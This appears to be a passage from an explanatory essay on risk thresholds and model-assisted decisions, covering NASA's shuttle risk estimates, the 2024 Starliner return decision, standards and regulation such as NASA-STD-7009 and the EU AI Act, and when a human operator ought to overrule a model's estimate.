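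### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. He reported in an appendix that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

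The shuttle's own record couldn't settle the matter. With a risk of 1 in 100, 24 flights would all be safe 79% of the time. Using the earlier calculation for rare events, 24 safe flights can only put the upper bound on the risk at about 12%. Other rockets provided more evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. Allowing for better technology and more careful inspection, he thought a risk below 1 in 100 might be achievable but 1 in 1,000 probably wasn't.

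Feynman also found an official paper stating that, because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be. The paper had given a requirement instead of an estimate. To avoid confusing the two, a team should write down its threshold and its estimate separately, with the evidence for each.

NASA could have decided that the shuttle was worth a risk of 1 in 100. Test pilots accept comparable risks, and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have grounded the shuttle for good. But the crew and someone with the authority to accept that risk would have had to know about it. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

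### Starliner

On 6 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station on its first crewed flight, carrying the NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five of the 28 small thrusters on its service module failed, and for a time the capsule couldn't fully control its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of the five and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts could return in the same capsule.

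The service module's thrusters would have to hold the capsule steady while larger engines slowed it out of orbit. Ground tests of a similar thruster showed that a Teflon part could overheat, swell and restrict the flow of propellant. But officials couldn't prove that the tests had reproduced the fault, because the thrusters in orbit had failed at different temperatures and after different numbers of pulses, The Space Review reported that August. Boeing built a model to predict how the thrusters would degrade between undocking and the end of the engine burn. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, said that Boeing believed in the model but NASA saw limitations in it (Howell, 2024, *There was some tension in the room*). Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said that nobody knew how much the capsule could use its thrusters on the way home before one of them caused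 a problem (*Whither Starliner?*, The Space Review, 2024).

On 24 August, NASA's leaders decided to bring the capsule back empty. NASA (2024) announced that the "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. The announcement gave no probability of losing the crew. The decision didn't need one, because the uncertainty was epistemic and NASA had run out of ways to reduce it while the capsule was in orbit.

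NASA could also keep Wilmore and Williams on the station and bring them home in a SpaceX Crew Dragon. That meant bumping two other astronauts from the next flight and turning a short test flight into a stay of several months, but it avoided the doubtful thrusters. Stich told reporters that Boeing wasn't in a position to make this trade-off, because it involved another company's spacecraft. That difference matters, because two organisations can agree on a risk and still need different thresholds if only one of them has another way to bring the crew home. If NASA considered losing the crew 1,000 times as bad as the disruption, it would need the risk of losing them to be below about 1 in 1,000 before putting them on Starliner. With no other spacecraft available, the threshold would have depended on the danger of staying on the station.

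*NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (SpacePolicyOnline.com, 2024) reports that all twelve NASA organisations polled chose the uncrewed return. They included the station and crew programmes, flight operations, four field centres, and separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, had expected more disagreement. A few days later, NASA and Boeing held a separate poll on undocking the empty capsule, and NASA reported a go, subject to weather and operational readiness.

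The poll was more orderly than the weeks before it. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) describes the findings of NASA's later investigation, which drew on 66 interviews and reported in 2026. Meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision was made at one. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others saw some managers' optimistic presentation of data as lobbying, and one compared arguing the other side to pushing a rock uphill. SpaceQ (2026) lists further findings, including selective sharing of data and overlapping roles that left it unclear who had authority.

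The investigators also describe yelling in meetings. Stich had told reporters in 2024 that the talks were tense but involved no yelling, though he may have meant only the final ones. Either way, the interviews show why a unanimous poll is weak evidence that everyone had spoken freely. In its release on the report, NASA concluded that its wish to have two companies flying astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

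NASA reached a cautious decision despite this process. Russ DeLoach, its safety chief, had said beforehand that he was focusing on preventing "organizational silence", even if that slowed things down. The Starliner teams had eleven weeks, compared with a few hours for the teleconference on the eve of Challenger's launch, and the extra time may have helped as much as the change in culture.

### Why the safe landing proves little

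Starliner landed in New Mexico early on 7 September 2024. CBS News reported that Stich agreed a crew would have landed safely too, but still defended the decision. Boeing's engineers had said all along that the capsule could bring the astronauts home.

Suppose one group put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 20, and both estimates were equally plausible before the landing. The first estimate implies a 99.9% chance of a safe landing, and the second a 95% chance. One safe landing raises the probability that the first estimate is right from 50% to only about 51%. If the risk was 1 in 20, NASA was right to keep the crew off the capsule, even though 19 in 20 such landings would have gone well.

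Engineers can learn more from measurements taken during the descent than from the landing, because comparing each thruster's readings with the model's predictions tests the model many times instead of once. For example, two of the service module's thrusters ran hotter than expected during the burn but kept working. NASA had disabled software that would have switched off malfunctioning thrusters, so a flight with that software active might have gone differently.

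In a more dangerous fault, one of the 12 thrusters on the crew capsule itself failed during the descent. In 2024, The Space Review reported that a backup thruster had prevented any loss of performance. But the investigators said the failure left only one thruster to control that axis, and concluded that losing it as well "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

*Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (2026) reports that NASA has since traced this failure to corrosion from leftover propellant. The backup thruster may have been exposed to the same residue. If so, the two thrusters were more likely to fail together than a calculation for independent faults would suggest. They also had a different design from the service module thrusters that NASA and Boeing had spent the summer arguing about, so even a perfect model of the service module thrusters would have left this risk out.

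NASA and Boeing now attribute the service module's thruster problems to a combination of heat and design features. This explanation would have been useful in August 2024, but it took two more years of tests to reach. According to NASA, they plan another uncrewed flight for December 2026 or January 2027 and hope to fly astronauts by 2028.

### What decision-makers must be told

After the Columbia accident, a NASA team that reviewed its lessons for the whole agency asked in 2004 for a common standard for models. NASA issued the standard in 2008 as NASA-STD-7009 and most recently revised it in 2024 as NASA-STD-7009B.

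Under this standard, anyone who reports a model's results to a decision-maker must also report their uncertainty. They can give a number or a description in words, or state plainly that they have neither. They must also assess the model's credibility, including how well tests support it, and warn the decision-maker if they have used the model outside its limits. For Columbia, that would have meant an explicit warning about Crater. The standard doesn't require the reported uncertainty to be calibrated, though, and it leaves the decision-maker free to go ahead.

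The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, so the Act may cover a model that advises staff at a power station. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would include many plasma models. Four of its provisions matter most here:

- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to keep those logs for at least six months.
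- Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier has to declare in the instructions.

None of these provisions explicitly requires a confidence estimate for each prediction. A supplier could apparently satisfy Article 15 with one overall accuracy figure, which might not help the operator judge the case on the screen. Six months of logs is also far too short a record for testing estimates of rare events. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).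 The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Nuclear regulators have so far mostly published plans and principles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI strategic plan sorts uses of AI into four levels of autonomy, from offering insight to running equipment without people. A model is at the second level if it makes recommendations affecting plant safety and a person checks and carries them out. In 2024 the Commission and its Canadian and British counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. It advises developers to match their precautions to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of a failure, but it creates no new legal duties.

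US law is firmer about who may override a rule. In an emergency, a nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions with a licensed senior operator's approval if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action appears adequate. In aviation, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and may break flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if it requests one. Neither exception allows an override merely to keep to a schedule.

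The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closest to asking for a confidence estimate. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency says a system should be able to indicate how reliable its output is, using measurements or a quantified level of uncertainty. It also calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for. The paper is guidance for companies seeking approval and isn't law.

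### Trust but verify

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, has tried to build a decision aid around plant staff's existing habits. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) observe that nuclear staff don't base a decision on a single source of data. Staff will probably reject a model that requires them to. The "trust but verify" approach treats the model as one more source and puts the means of checking it on the same screen.

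One application diagnoses faults in the pumps that supply a nuclear plant with cooling water. It shows the diagnosis and its confidence beside current plant readings, recent trends and the range of each variable in the training data. It also has a place for a warning that the current readings are unlike that data.

An experiment with data from a condensate pump shows why confidence isn't enough by itself. Walker and colleagues trained models to predict the temperature of the pump's motor, using only periods when the cooling water warmed by 15°F or less, then tested them on periods when it warmed by more. A random forest's 95% intervals contained the true temperature in 43% of the test cases nearest to the training data and 4% of the farthest. Another model's intervals contained nearly all the distant values, but only because they were too wide to be useful. A separate detector correctly flagged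 94% of the test cases as unfamiliar.

Walker and colleagues' definition of "trust but verify" has a weakness. It requires an operator both to follow the model's recommendation ("trust") and to look at other information ("verify"), so an operator who checks the readings, finds the model wrong and overrules it hasn't followed the approach.

Walker and colleagues' planned test has a similar problem. Participants would decide in 12 scenarios whether to perform or delay maintenance, some with the model's recommendation and some without. The main measure is participants' confidence, and Walker and colleagues would take higher confidence as a sign of better decisions. But in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, explanations raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Walker and colleagues also plan to record accuracy, which would be the better main measure. To avoid misunderstandings,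 they also want to replace the diagnosis and its confidence level with a plain instruction. That would turn a status display into a command display, and in the icing experiment, wrong command displays did more harm than wrong status displays.

### When an experienced operator disagrees

Walker and colleagues asked 32 people at a nuclear instrumentation conference whether they would trust a model that contradicted their own conclusion. Seven said they would, nine said they wouldn't, and 16 were neutral. Probably few of them were operators who would use the application, but the even split is understandable, since both sides have a good case.

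The argument for using the estimate is that somebody has tested it. An operator's memory of being right before is a poor substitute for a log. A model also gives the same answer to the same inputs at the end of a night shift or when a launch is already two days late. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies.

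The case for following the operator when she disagrees with the model is that she may have information the model lacks, such as an odd noise from a pump or a weather front arriving early. The model's test results are also averages over all cases. If she is skilled, she will object more often when the model is wrong, so the model will be less accurate than its average in the cases where they disagree.

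We can calculate how good she has to be. Suppose a calibrated model puts the risk of a violation at 10% on each of 100 days, and 10 of those days are bad and 90 are good. Because 10% is below the threshold of 25%, the model's estimate means go on all 100 days.

| Operator objects on | Days with an objection | Violations on those days | Better to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of bad days, 10% of good days | 15 | 6 (40%) | Operator |
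| 60% of bad days, 30% of good days | 33 | 6 (18%) | Estimate |
| 30% of bad days, 30% of good days | 30 | 3 (10%) | Estimate |

The model is equally well calibrated in all three rows, so its test results can't settle the disagreement. The team needs the operator's track record on days when she and the model disagreed, which is a good reason to log her view before she sees the estimate.

If there is time, the director should ask what she knows that the model doesn't use, and whether a quick measurement could settle it. The National Research Council, writing about nuclear weapons experts, describes judgement as knowing what questions to ask and drawing conclusions from limited and sometimes conflicting evidence, and adds that it "is not simply assertion". But experienced people sometimes notice a problem before they can say what it is, and a rule that ignored every unexplained objection would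 discard that evidence.

Under time pressure, the team needs a rule that it can apply without a discussion:

1. If a hard limit forbids go, the call is no-go, whatever the operator or the estimate indicates.
2. If standing down is safe, go requires both an estimate below the threshold and the operator's agreement. She doesn't have to explain an objection until afterwards.
3. If the estimate is above the threshold, nobody may override it to go during the countdown. New evidence can change the call only through a new valid estimate or a measurement that the team agreed in advance would count.
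4. If both options are dangerous, follow the estimate unless the operator can name a specific fact that the model leaves out. In that case, follow the operator.

The second and third points are meant to favour no-go. Under them, the engineers' objection alone would have been enough to stop the Challenger launch. But in the table's second row, accepting every objection loses 33 units over the 100 days, while going ahead on those days loses 24. The extra loss of 9 units is reasonable if the model might leave out a danger to a crew, but not if the worst outcome is a wasted tank of propellant. In that case, the team can use its log to decide, between countdowns, whether an objection should still be enough to stop the launch.

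The fourth point applies when acting and not acting both carry risks, as they do for a satellite operator deciding whether to move a satellite. Suppose the collision probability is well below the threshold, the tracking is good, and an experienced controller wants to manoeuvre anyway. If she knows that the other satellite started a manoeuvre an hour ago, the estimate is out of date and she should overrule it. If she only has a bad feeling about the encounter, the satellite stays where it is and her objection goes in the log.
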